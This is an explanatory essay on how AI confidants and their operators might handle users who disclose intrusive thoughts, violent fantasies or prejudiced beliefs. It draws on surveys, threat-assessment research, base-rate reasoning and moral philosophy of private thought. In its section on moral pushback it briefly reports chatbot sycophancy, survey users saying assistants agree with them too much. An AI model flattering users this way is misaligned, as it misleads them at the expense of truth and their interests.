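# How an AI confidant should respond when someone privately voices unacceptable thoughts

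## What happens when someone confides an unacceptable thought to an AI?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for work and to talk about their private lives. An assistant becomes an AI confidant when someone tells it private things, whether or not its makers built it for that use. Some people confide unacceptable thoughts, meaning hostile, taboo or morally questionable thoughts that they would expect others to condemn. Often they don't intend to act on them. The assistant can accept what the person says, object to it, change the subject or end the chat. In rare cases, the company that runs the assistant calls the police.

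Three invented people will help to keep the discussion concrete.

Late one night, the mother of a six-week-old baby tells an AI that she keeps picturing herself dropping her daughter down the stairs. The image comes whenever she carries the baby, she can't make it stop, and it horrifies her.

A man who lost his job last year writes that he enjoys imagining his old manager's death, that he has a few favourite versions, and that he would never do it.

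A man with a knife stole a woman's bag and phone. Since then she has despised his whole ethnic group. She asks an AI assistant whether she is right.

### Thoughts, fantasies, beliefs and plans

The mother has intrusive thoughts, which are unwanted thoughts or images that come to mind on their own and usually cause distress. A milder example is the sudden idea of jumping that many people get on a high balcony. Her horror would affect how a clinician reads her message. According to the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline*, if a mother has recurrent unwanted images of deliberately harming her baby, but they distress her and she has no wish to act on them, they are probably obsessional symptoms and carry a low risk of harm. The guideline separates these from cases in which the mother states an intent to harm the child or doesn't seem troubled by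 the idea.

The former employee has a fantasy, an imagined scene that a person chooses to dwell on, whether or not they wish it would come true. His lack of distress is less significant than it would be in the mother's case, because people generally get some satisfaction from their fantasies. He may also have a hostile wish, a desire for someone to come to harm. One way to tell is to ask how he would feel if he read the manager's obituary. If he would be pleased, he has the wish as well as the fantasy, but if he would be shocked, he probably has only the fantasy. Even the wish could be fulfilled without him doing anything, for example if the manager died of a heart attack.

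The robbery victim's thought is closer to a prejudiced belief, an unfavourable judgement of people based on their group that goes beyond the evidence. Unlike a mental picture or a wish, a belief can be false, so another person can argue with it. But she is also afraid, and angry with one particular man, and neither feeling is a mistake about the world. She also phrased her view as a question, which suggests she hasn't quite made up her mind.

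As far as their messages show, none of the three has an intention, meaning a settled decision to act. A plan adds the means, the place or the time to an intention. A threat is an act of communication in which one person conveys to another that he or she will do harm. People sometimes make threats they don't intend to carry out, just to frighten someone, and sometimes plan an attack without threatening anybody. The former employee isn't threatening his manager by describing a daydream to an assistant, but he might well be if he emailed the same description to the manager.

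These distinctions are hard to apply to a single message because people in very different states can write the same sentence. A new father could write "I keep thinking about killing him" about his infant son, sick with dread at an image he never asked for. The former employee could write it about a favourite daydream, and the robbery victim could write it in a rage about the man with the knife. A novelist could be trying it out as a line of dialogue. Someone who has bought a gun and learned when the manager leaves work could be partly disclosing a plan. An AI can learn almost nothing from the sentence about how the writer feels about the thought, whether they invite it, or what they have done about it. The writer may not be sure either, or may be moving from one state to another.

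An assistant also has less to go on than a friend would. In a typed chat, it can't see the user's face or hear their voice, and it doesn't know what happened to them last week unless they mention it. But it can ask, and people write to assistants at length. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, says in *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, that a search for "how to bomb" is cryptic, while a conversation with a chatbot contains far more from which to judge whether a threat is real.

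### How many people confide, and why they choose a machine

The most detailed recent figures come from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that the polling firm YouGov carried out for Elon University in May 2026. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to AI for some social or personal purpose in the past six months, even if only for entertainment. Of the 1,000 such users who answered the full questionnaire, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, which works out to about one in ten of all online adults.

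Another poll put the share much higher. In Verasight's *A third have told an AI something* (2025), 32% of Americans said that within the past 30 days they had confided something to an AI that they hadn't told the people close to them. The sample was only 353 people, with a margin of error of nearly seven points. The wording probably also explains some of the gap, since it would cover a man who asks a chatbot about a rash before he mentions it to his wife, though he may not mind her knowing. Spread Privacy's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a post on the blog of the search company DuckDuckGo, also reports 32%, but only among AI users. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has some interest in the result.

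Young people are more likely to turn to AI for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a higher share in that age group than among older Americans. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that more than three in five AI users aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland called AI a "life adviser" or a "confidant".

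All of these numbers are self-reported. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) instead examined participants' ChatGPT conversations and found personal data in 35% of them, and in more than half of those about mental health. But personal data isn't necessarily secret. It also appeared in more than half of the conversations about job searches and emails, because people included names and work histories.

None of these studies counted unacceptable thoughts. The closest to direct evidence is a set of written survey answers, published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, about what people tell AI and nobody else. Most of the answers concern health, money, sex and relationships, but some people mention intrusive thoughts, how much they despise a supervisor, their mental state after giving birth, or their feelings about race and religion. One respondent says, "I use terrible language and express horrible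 ideas to AI", and explains that real people would take such questions seriously and think the person asking was dangerous. Because the published answers are a selection from volunteers, they can't be used to estimate how common such disclosures are. Some respondents declined to answer, and a few asked why they would tell a pollster something they tell no one else, so any survey of this subject will miss people like them.

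In these answers, people repeatedly say that AI doesn't judge, though 17% of the users in the survey said they at least sometimes feel judged after talking to a chatbot. Many of the answers are more about consequences than judgment. One respondent, who has bipolar disorder, tells a chatbot, but not a therapist, about suicidal thoughts, for fear that the therapist would force a hospital stay. The mother has a similar reason to keep quiet. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* notes that many patients hide thoughts of harming their baby out of shame and fear that the authorities will take the child away. Someone in that position may see an assistant as the only listener who can't act on what they say.

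The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 73% of users say they are open and honest with AI, but only 31% have a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations are private. Perhaps most users worry about people they know finding out, not strangers at a technology company, but the survey didn't include a question about this.

### Who else can see the chat

A chat window shows one user and one assistant, but other parties can become involved in the conversation. OpenAI is a useful example because 83% of the users in the Elon University survey had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's arrangements.

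The model writes the replies, and separate automated systems scan users' messages and behaviour for signs of harm or breaches of the company's rules. When these systems flag an account or a conversation, trained employees read the exchange in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If the company concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. This kind of voluntary report to an authority is called a referral.

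Human reviewers are there because software is poor at making the distinctions above. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". In The Star article, Marple lists fiction and fantasy among the causes of false alarms, and the former employee's messages fit that description fairly well. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a threat, as when OpenAI banned a Canadian user without telling the police, months before that user killed eight people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material, and a reviewer who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

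The police hear about very few users. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company didn't say how many involved threats against particular people, or how many conversations they came from. Based on an older figure from The Star of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, 200 referrals would be roughly one for every four million users over three months. Employees must read more chats than they refer, because referrals come only at the end of the review.

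Other companies have their own arrangements, and a person who runs a downloaded model on a home computer may have no reviewer. But on the large commercial services, someone who confides in an assistant may also be confiding, without thinking about it, in the company that runs it.

### Three separate decisions

An AI confidant's designers have to decide what attitude the assistant should take toward the person, whether it should object to the thought, and whether it should tell anyone else. People tend to confuse these decisions, assuming that accepting someone means agreeing with them, or that a thought bad enough to condemn must be bad enough to report.

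The American psychologist Carl Rogers used the term unconditional positive regard for a therapist's acceptance of a client as a person, whatever the client says or feels. A therapist can accept a client in this way without approving of what the client says. Similarly, an assistant could treat the robbery victim with complete warmth, take her fear seriously, and still tell her that one robber is no evidence about millions of strangers.

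Telling her so would be moral pushback, which covers any reply, gentle or blunt, that tells the user that a view, wish or plan is wrong. The opposite failing is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35% of users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. Pushback suits some of the invented cases better than others. The robbery victim has asked a direct question, and silence might seem like a yes. The mother already condemns the image in her head, and a reply that condemned it too could confirm her fear that she is a monster. It is hard to say what the assistant would object to in the former employee's case. He has stated no false belief and made no plan, so whether to object depends on whether it is wrong to enjoy imagining something one would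 never do.

Whether to tell anyone should depend on danger, and the ugliness of a thought is a poor guide to that. The mother's image may be the most shocking of the three, yet the Canadian guideline would put her at low risk if she is as distressed as she sounds and has no wish to hurt her child. It advises clinicians to assess such thoughts fully before contacting child protection, since that may prove unnecessary. It also says that these thoughts are usually dangerous only alongside postpartum psychosis (a severe illness in which a new mother loses touch with reality) or suicidal feelings. A clinician can check for both by talking to her, while an employee at an AI company has only the transcript.

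In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to close a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). The former employee could easily take a closed chat as a verdict on him, whatever the company meant by it, and he would have no chance to explain himself.

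Different parties also make these decisions. In OpenAI's system, the model determines the tone of the reply and whether to object within seconds. Company staff decide later whether to make a referral, and the user may never learn that they considered one. Someone else may therefore read the chat even if the model's reply was kind.

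## How common are such thoughts, and can the dangerous ones be told apart?

A model reading the former employee's messages, or a reviewer at the company behind it, needs some idea of how unusual they are. A fantasy about killing a manager is alarming in itself if hardly anybody has one, but if most people have imagined something similar, the reader has to look for other signs of danger.

### Fantasies of killing

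In 1993, the psychologists Kenrick and Sheets asked American undergraduates to describe the last time they had thought about killing someone, including what prompted the thought and who the victim was. *The Relationship Between a Predisposition to Think About Killing and Media Violence* (Boyson, 2006) reports that 68% of the students described at least one homicidal fantasy, most often after feeling personally threatened. A follow-up study found 69%. Men's fantasies were longer and more detailed than women's, and more often about strangers or co-workers.

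Later surveys have found rates both higher and lower than that figure. In *The material culture of homicidal fantasies* (2000), Crabb asked 295 students about a recent incident in which they had thought about killing someone, and 45% could recall one. The University of Texas at Austin (2005) reported that 91% of men and 84% of women in the psychologist David Buss's research had fantasized about murder at least once. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Someone whose only such fantasy was of strangling a bully at 14 would count in a lifetime survey but not in one about recent incidents.

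The University of Cambridge reports that in a Zurich study led by its criminologist Manuel Eisner, about 25% of 17-year-old boys and 13% of girls said that in the past 30 days they had imagined killing someone they knew. By age 20, the figures had dropped to 14% and 5.5%. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) follows the same group to age 24 and reports that violent thoughts kept declining among the men but levelled off among the women.

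In Zurich, 17-year-old boys who reported mistreatment were more likely to have violent fantasies, which included beating or humiliating someone as well as killing. Among boys who reported no bullying or other mistreatment in the past year, the probability of having had such a fantasy in the past month was 56%. Among those who reported ten kinds of mistreatment, it was 97%. A listener may therefore learn more from a violent fantasy about what someone has been through than about what they will do.

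All of these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and most respondents were students. Boyson points out that remembering one fantasy is little evidence of habitually having such thoughts, and that the few attempts to measure the habit relied on a single question. In an earlier survey by Boyson and two colleagues, students who thought more about killing were no more aggressive than the others and scored higher on empathy. Boyson suspects that the measure was at fault, though the finding could be real.

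Hospital records give a much lower figure. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male* cites an analysis of American emergency departments that put the prevalence of homicidal thoughts at 0.25%. Staff presumably write such thoughts down only when a patient mentions them or seems dangerous.

The surveys show that a great many people who have never killed anyone have imagined it, but not that the thought is harmless. When Buss asked people how likely they would be to carry out their fantasies if nobody could find out, men's estimates quadrupled. The most common reason they gave for holding back was fear of getting caught and spending their lives in prison. The higher estimates may still be very low, though, and people may be poor judges of what they would do in a situation they will never face.

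Su, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, surveyed 5,726 Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Of these, 9.9% said they had thought about murdering someone in the past six months, 2.8% had made plans, 1.3% had made preparations and 0.6% had made an attempt. If everyone who reported an attempt also reported the thought, about one in sixteen of the students with murderous thoughts had tried to act on them. Some students may have counted a bad fight as an attempt, since 0.6% is roughly a hundred times the world's annual murder rate (6.1 per 100,000 people in 2022). Even if all the reported attempts were real, the great majority of students who had the thought did not try to kill anyone.

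A fantasy about killing is weak evidence that someone is a murderer. Suppose that every murderer has had one, and that 68% of everyone else has too. Learning that a man has had such a fantasy then multiplies the odds that he is a murderer by 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5. With the Zurich figure of 25% for teenage boys in a single month, the multiplier is at most 4. Murderers are so rare that the odds remain very low in either case.

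Repeated rehearsal may be a stronger sign of danger than a passing thought. Eisner and colleagues cite studies of ordinary people, psychiatric patients and convicted offenders in which those who rehearsed aggressive "scripts", or mental run-throughs of an attack, were more likely to be violent. Lab Manager's *Offenders' Deadly Thoughts May Hold Answer to Reducing Crime* describes similar research in which offenders with homicidal thoughts were more likely to commit various serious crimes. The HCR-20, a widely used clinical tool for assessing the risk of violence, therefore includes violent thoughts and fantasies as one item among others. The former employee has a few favourite versions and seems to be rehearsing, so a careful listener would want to know more about him.

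### Unwanted thoughts

Psychologists have mostly studied thoughts like the mother's separately from fantasies, as part of research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In a 1978 questionnaire study by Rachman and de Silva, about 80% of people who were not psychiatric patients said they had "intrusive, unacceptable thoughts and impulses". This suggested that the thoughts were ordinary, and that OCD might develop from the way some people interpret them.

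Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues interviewed 777 university students in 13 countries for *Part 1—you can run but you can't hide* (2014), and 93.6% reported at least one intrusive thought in the previous three months. But the interview covered many kinds of thought. Live Science's *Most People Have Unwanted, Worrying Thoughts* gives the examples of feeling contaminated, picturing one's house on fire and having a sudden urge to hurt someone. Doubts were the most common kind and repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, were the least common, so it would be wrong to tell the mother that 94% of people have thoughts like hers.

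*Obsessive intrusive thoughts in nonclinical subjects* (1993) describes an older survey of 293 students, none of whom had a diagnosed mental health problem. The survey is more useful here because it covered particular thoughts. According to Good Medicine's *normal intrusive thoughts*, which lists the results, about half of the students had thought of hitting people or animals with a car. Among the women, 17% had thought of fatally pushing a stranger and 9% a friend. Among the men, the figures were 34% and 22%.

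Researchers disagree about how closely these everyday intrusions resemble those of people with OCD. *Abnormal and normal obsessions* (2007) reanalysed Rachman and de Silva's data and concluded that psychologists could tell the two kinds apart better than chance. *Content difference between normal and abnormal obsessions* (2007), a study of 133 undergraduates, also found differences in content. These results are relevant to whether the mother might need treatment, but they don't show whether she is dangerous.

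The evidence for separating her from the former employee is limited. Clinicians tend to assume that an unwanted aggressive thought and a rehearsed aggressive script carry very different risks, but *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* (Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues, 2022) calls this premature. The two ideas overlap, and few studies compare them directly because researchers have generally studied unwanted thoughts in people with OCD and scripts in people with a history of violence. The assumption may well be right, but an assistant shouldn't treat distress as proof of safety.

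### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessment is a structured way to judge whether a person is moving towards violence, based on their behaviour as well as their words. The US Secret Service pioneered it to protect presidents and other officials, and police forces, schools and employers have since adopted it.

Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) distinguish making a threat from posing one, which means moving towards an attack. The distinction is central to the field because people can do either without the other.

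The main evidence comes from a Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) reports that none of the 43 who attacked had directly threatened the target beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of the 83 had threatened the target or the police. Yet two-thirds had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

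This makes sense for the attacker, since a threatening letter to a governor is likely to bring more guards. A chat with an AI confidant is more like the diary. An attacker might feel safe mentioning a plan there, so a company would be foolish to dismiss everything users say in private as just talk. But many people who will never attack anyone also feel safe there.

Fein and Vossekuil found that attacks on public figures were almost never impulsive. The idea developed over weeks, months or years, and attackers usually saw violence as a way to solve a problem or reach a goal. They then had to prepare, for example by finding out where the target would be and getting a weapon. Other people can often notice these preparations, so investigators look for them rather than relying on how angry someone sounds.

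Their guide also advises investigators to start by presuming that someone who has only shown an unusual interest in a public figure isn't a threat, and to look for evidence that he is. The case is more serious if he has acted on the interest, for example by going to the target's home. Once he has started looking for a weapon, they should presume that he is a threat and look for evidence that he isn't.

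### What attackers told other people

Threat assessors call it leakage when someone tells a third party that they intend to do harm. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* explains that researchers distinguish eight potential warning signs, including leakage, direct threats and identification with earlier attackers.

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Public records showed that 79 of them (46.5%) had communicated an intent to do harm beforehand. Only 35 of the 79 had mentioned a shooting, while 44 had talked about violence more generally. Such communication was much more common among the young, and 18 of the 21 shooters aged 20 or under had told someone. Shooters most often told a co-worker or boss, or a wife or girlfriend.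 Five told a bartender or waitress, and three told a mental health professional.

Shooters who leaked their plans were more likely than other shooters to have been suicidal and to have had counselling. Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage is better understood as a cry for help than as a bid for fame. That may be right, but people who have been in counselling may simply leave more records of what they said.

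*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI study, used police files but covered only 63 shooters. It found leakage in 56% of cases. Its definition of leakage is broader and includes clues about feelings and fantasies that may signal an intent to attack, so the figure is hard to apply to someone who hasn't attacked anyone. An investigator would probably count the former employee's daydreams as leakage only if he went on to shoot his manager.

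Both percentages are shares of attackers who told someone. A company reading a chat needs to know what share of people who say such things go on to attack. Nobody seems to have measured this for conversations with AI, but it must be far lower, because many people imagine killing someone and few do it. Even among cases that worried someone enough to report them to the police, Fein and Vossekuil say that the overwhelming majority don't end in an attack. People who say nothing aren't necessarily safe either, because around half of the shooters in these two studies apparently told nobody.

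### Signs that matter more than a violent theme

A violent theme alone is a poor guide to danger because many harmless conversations have one, such as those about crime novels. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) reports that mass attackers display a range of concerning behaviours as they escalate towards violence. The most useful signs to look for in a conversation are a named target, the means to attack, a chosen time, preparations, and a feeling that violence is the last resort.

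In 64% of the FBI's cases, the shooter meant to attack at least one particular victim. The former employee shows this sign, since all his fantasies are about one man. But so does anyone who has daydreamed about hurting a bad boss. A specific target therefore means much more when combined with another sign.

The means are usually a weapon. In the FBI study, 40% of the shooters had legally bought a gun for the attack, while 35% used one they already had. Buying a gun soon after a grievance is therefore more worrying than having owned one for a long time, but the lack of a purchase proves little if the person already owns a gun.

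A date or deadline can make a long-standing resentment urgent. Fein and Vossekuil describe a woman who covered her walls with posters of a film actor and said they would both "be dead in a week". An approaching event can have the same effect. Some of the shooters the FBI studied attacked soon after losing a job, a court case or a relationship, although these losses seem to have hastened attacks that were already developing.

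Preparation includes following the target, testing security, or working out a route. Of the 34 shooters whose planning Silver and colleagues could date, 77% had planned for at least a week. Only 14% of all the shooters were known to have approached or watched their target beforehand, probably because most of them attacked a place they already knew. For 35% of the adults, that place was a current or former workplace, whose layout they wouldn't need to ask an assistant about.

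The last sign is that the person no longer sees any other way out. Fein and Vossekuil tell investigators to ask about despair, recent losses and thoughts of suicide. Nearly half of the shooters the FBI studied had been suicidal at some time before the attack, mostly in the year before it. Someone who says that nothing matters after Friday is more worrying than someone who describes a gory fantasy and then asks for help with a job application.

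By these signs, almost nothing in the mother's message is concerning, except that the baby is always within reach. The robbery victim's hatred of a group isn't much of a sign either, since hate crime and ideology were each the main grievance in only two of the 63 FBI cases. Silver and colleagues do warn that it is a bad sign when someone's wish to punish one person spreads to a whole institution or community. The robbery victim's anger has spread in this way, but she hasn't said that she wants to punish anybody.

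The former employee is harder to judge. He has a target and a grievance about a job, and he keeps rehearsing the violence in his head. The FBI's *See What, Tell Who*, a leaflet for the public, lists "repeated or detailed fantasies about violence" among its warning signs. But he has mentioned no weapon, date or preparation, and he says he would never do it. An assistant could find out more by asking how he has been lately and whether he has ever thought of really doing it, though he could lie.

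None of these findings provides a test for who is dangerous. Silver and colleagues made almost no comparisons with people who weren't shooters, so they can't say how many harmless people show the same signs, and they warn readers not to use their findings as a checklist. Other researchers have since compared 63 active shooters with people of the same age and sex whom a federal team had assessed as possible dangers. The people under assessment had behaved in ways that looked more worrying, and their anger was more likely to have alarmed someone. The shooters were more likely to have been through a humiliating experience. Perhaps the most alarming people attract attention early enough for someone to step in, or the usual warning signs may pick out the wrong people.

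### Why an accurate detector would still flag mostly harmless people

Even if an AI company had a detector that read all these signs very well, the very low base rate of serious violence would still be a problem. A base rate is how common something is in the whole population, before any particular sign is considered. The following example uses invented figures to illustrate the effect.

Suppose a company has one billion users, 1,000 of whom will commit serious violence. Its detector catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about a million others, so only about one flagged user in 1,100, or 0.09%, would be dangerous.

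Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

P(attack | flag) = P(flag | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(flag)

The left-hand side is the probability that a user will attack, given that the detector has flagged them. On the right, P(flag | attack) is the share of attackers that the detector flags, 0.9. P(attack) is the base rate, one in a million, and P(flag) is the share of all users that it flags, about 0.001. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.000001 and dividing by 0.001 gives 0.0009, so about 0.09% of the people the detector flags are attackers. This figure is easy to confuse with the 90% of attackers that it flags.

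The figure of 1,000 attackers in a billion users may be too low. At the global murder rate, there would be about 61,000 murders a year among a billion people. If 61,000 users were going to attack, a much larger share of the flags would be correct, but about 19 out of 20 flagged users would still be harmless.

Now suppose the company runs the same detector only on 10,000 users who have named a target and made preparations, and that 100 of them will attack. The detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 9,900, so about 90% of its flags are correct.

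The detector is equally accurate in both groups, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone will attack by 900 (0.9 ÷ 0.001) in each. For an ordinary user, that raises the odds from about 1 to a million to only about 1 to 1,100. In the smaller group, it raises them from 1 to 99 to about 9 to 1. The target and the preparations raise the odds more than the flag does, by a factor of about ten thousand.

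The second result is too optimistic, though. The 9,900 harmless people in the smaller group have also named a target and made preparations, so they closely resemble attackers, and a detector would probably wrongly flag them at a much higher rate than the general public. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

| | All users | Users with a target and preparations | The same users, with more false alarms |
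|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 1 billion | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Will attack | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Attackers flagged | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Others wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | about 1 million | about 10 | 1,980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.09% | about 90% | about 4% |

A narrower search also misses more attackers. If 1,000 of the billion users will attack and only 100 of them are in the smaller group, the company never examines the other 900. Some of them may have told the assistant nothing, and others may have mentioned only a vague wish to hurt people, as did most of the shooters who leaked their intent in the study by Peterson and colleagues.

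Nobody knows the real error rates. To measure them, a company would have to find out what happened to the people it flagged and to a large sample of those it didn't. Attacks are so rare that even a huge sample might contain only a few. A company may also never learn that someone arrested for an assault was one of its users.

Intervention makes the measurement harder still. Fein and Vossekuil note that prompt responses to threats may have stopped many people from acting on them. If the police visit a flagged user and he never attacks anyone, the flag may have been a false alarm, or the visit may have stopped him.

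## Can a thought be wrong if it is never acted on?

Suppose the former employee is telling the truth and will never hurt his manager. Some people would still think it wrong of him to enjoy picturing the manager's death, while others would say his thoughts are his own business. Philosophers disagree about this too. A listener needs some view on it, since there is little reason to reproach someone for a thought that isn't wrong.

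### The case that no thought is off limits

The American philosopher George Sher takes the most permissive position. In *A Wild West of the Mind* (2021), he calls the mind a "morality-free zone" and lists 23 examples of thoughts that he says are not morally wrong to have. One is wishing that someone you dislike would die, which is close to the former employee's case. Another is believing that some group is morally or intellectually inferior, which is close to the robbery victim's. Sher thinks such beliefs are false and often noxious, but he denies that anyone does wrong by holding them. His list also includes fantasies of rape and of murdering children.

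Sher denies only that people have a moral duty to avoid thoughts that stay private. Director (2022) explains in *The Sheriff in Our Minds* that Sher accepts that a thought can reflect badly on someone's character and that a belief can be unjustified by the evidence. He also accepts that a motive can make an action worse, so pushing a man to hurt him is worse than pushing him out of the way of a train.

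Sher defends this partly by rejecting the usual reasons for forbidding thoughts. Some thoughts make harm more likely, but he argues that the risk is never high enough to make the thought itself wrong, because most people with nasty thoughts control themselves and can always choose not to act on them. He also considers theories based on virtue and on duty, including Kant's, and finds no convincing reason in them to forbid any thought.

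The rest of Sher's case is about the burden that moral rules about thinking would impose. A rule against shooting someone covers a distinct act, which starts with a decision to pull the trigger and ends when the bullet hits. Thoughts are harder to separate because one leads to another. To be sure of never imagining shooting a man, you might have to avoid certain films and stop remembering how he wronged you, since the memory could lead to the fantasy. Sher compares the spread of such a rule to dye spreading through water. In a passage quoted in *Risky Thoughts* (Swenson, 2023), he says that a person who tried to obey it would always have an "internal censor" at work, and so could never think freely.

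This is a good reason not to give the mother a rule against having the image. She would have to keep checking for it, and she would break the rule whenever she carried the baby.

### Thoughts that are too risky

Director doubts that thoughts differ from actions in the way Sher supposes. If a man knows that driving down his enemy's street will send him into a murderous rage, it is wrong for him to drive there, although driving is normally harmless. Rules about actions therefore also spread to normally harmless acts.

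Director also compares a man who silently thinks that the Holocaust was justified with one who says so aloud, alone on a mountain where nobody can hear him. If the second man does something wrong, it is hard to see why the first doesn't. But Sher could reply that neither does, and the comparison gives a reader who accepts that reply no reason to change their mind.

Swenson's objection is harder to answer because he agrees with Sher that most nasty thoughts are harmless and that constant vigilance would be a terrible burden. But he asks about a man who intends to commit a murder tomorrow and who almost always does what he intends. Sher treats an intention as a private thought, so on his view this man, who could still change his mind, has done nothing wrong until he begins to act.

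Swenson doubts that being able to stop yourself is much of a safeguard if you almost certainly won't. He imagines a man called Peter who must hide a gun either for a murderous robot or for himself. If the robot gets the gun, there is a 1% chance that it will kill someone. If Peter gets it, there is a 99% chance that he will. Peter could choose not to kill, but he should obviously still leave the gun for the robot.

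This seems to me a real problem for the claim that no thought is ever wrong, but it leaves most of the freedom Sher defends in place. Swenson says that his remaining disagreement with Sher is one of degree. He suggests that people shouldn't deliberately entertain a thought they know to be too risky, and should try to turn away from one when they notice it. He also suggests that they ask themselves every few weeks or so whether their thinking is falling into a risky pattern.

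That last piece of advice could help both the former employee and the robbery victim. Swenson describes a professor who spends years telling himself, without good evidence, that his students are spoiled brats. He may never insult them, but he will probably teach them badly. The robbery victim could similarly treat people badly if she manages staff or marks exams. The former employee, who keeps returning to his favourite scenes, could ask himself whether they are still only fantasies.

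In *A Defense of Weak Moralism*, Coates (2023) gives another argument against Sher. He says that valuing anything places rational limits on what goes on in one's mind. A woman who values her friendships, for example, has a reason not to gloat over her friends' failures, even in private. If Coates is right, Sher can't treat every limit on thought as an intrusion, since some follow from what the thinker already cares about.

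### Blame for what we don't choose

The mother didn't choose her image, and the robbery victim probably didn't decide to despise anyone. Many people would say this clears them both, because nobody is to blame for what they can't control, but Adams (1985) disagrees in *Involuntary Sins*.

Adams asks you to imagine discovering that you resent a woman who has made great sacrifices for you. This ingratitude is surely a fault, but it is hard to trace to anything you chose. Perhaps you treated her badly in the past, but you did that because you were already ungrateful. Perhaps you should have fought the feeling sooner, but you hadn't noticed it. You hadn't noticed it because you cared more about thinking well of yourself than about the truth, and you didn't choose to be that way either. Adams concludes that the ingratitude is bad in its own right. In his view, what we are for and against "in our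 hearts" matters morally, even if we can do nothing about it.

He then has to explain why we aren't also to blame for pneumonia. His tentative answer is that we are responsible for states of mind that are about something, if we have enough information to appreciate its moral importance. This excludes hunger and many of the feelings of small children. Being responsible for a desire doesn't make the desire bad, though. Someone who wakes up on a workday wanting to go to the beach has done nothing wrong, because there is nothing wrong with going to the beach. Wanting another person to suffer, for its own sake, is generally a fault.

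The robbery victim is at fault by this standard. Adams counts it as a moral failing to see the members of a group as less capable than they are, or to believe that they lack rights they have. He even blames a man brought up in the Hitler Youth for his beliefs, though he says the man's upbringing gives him a claim to mercy. He would presumably also treat the robbery and the fear it left behind as grounds for mercy, but not as an exemption from blame.

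The former employee is at fault if he wants his manager to die. If he only enjoys the daydream, what Adams says about desire doesn't settle whether he is at fault.

Adams doesn't discuss unwanted images, but by his reasoning the mother should be blameless, since she is against what she pictures. His argument could still frighten her, because he holds that failing to notice a bad attitude is no excuse for having it, and she might conclude that she secretly hates her daughter. Director's treatment of such cases is safer. He excuses intrusive thoughts because the person doesn't control them, and says that people with OCD find it freeing to realise this.

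### Enjoying an evil fantasy

The former employee can't use the mother's excuse, because he chooses to dwell on his fantasy. Whether that makes it wrong may depend on whether he wants it to happen. The philosopher Christopher Cherry calls a fantasy "surrogate" if it stands in for something the person would like to happen, and "autonomous" if the person has no such wish. For example, a man has an autonomous fantasy if he enjoys imagining a bank robbery but would be appalled to see one. Shim and Liao, in *Ethics and Imagination*, report that autonomous fantasies are far less of a moral problem on Cherry's view, and perhaps no problem at all.

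Yet according to Smuts's *The Ethics of Singing Along* (2013), Cherry also thought that imagining hurting someone you have met does that person a kind of harm. Director defends a similar idea with the example of Alastair, whose friends constantly fantasise about killing him. They never act on it and he never finds out, but he wants his friends to think well of him, and they don't. Director concludes that Alastair's life is going worse than he knows. The argument is weaker for the manager, who may not care what a former employee thinks of him.

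Smuts argues that an evil fantasy can be bad without harming anyone. He compares two imaginary worlds, each with a single survivor of a nuclear war. In one, the survivor spends her free time imagining cats playing on sunny windowsills. In the other, the survivor spends his afternoons fantasizing about torturing children. No children are left for him to hurt, but most people would still prefer the first world. Smuts takes this to show that enjoying evil is bad in itself, even if the evil is imaginary. He adds that if someone relished the news of a disfiguring car crash, the pleasure would be no better if the report turned out to be false.

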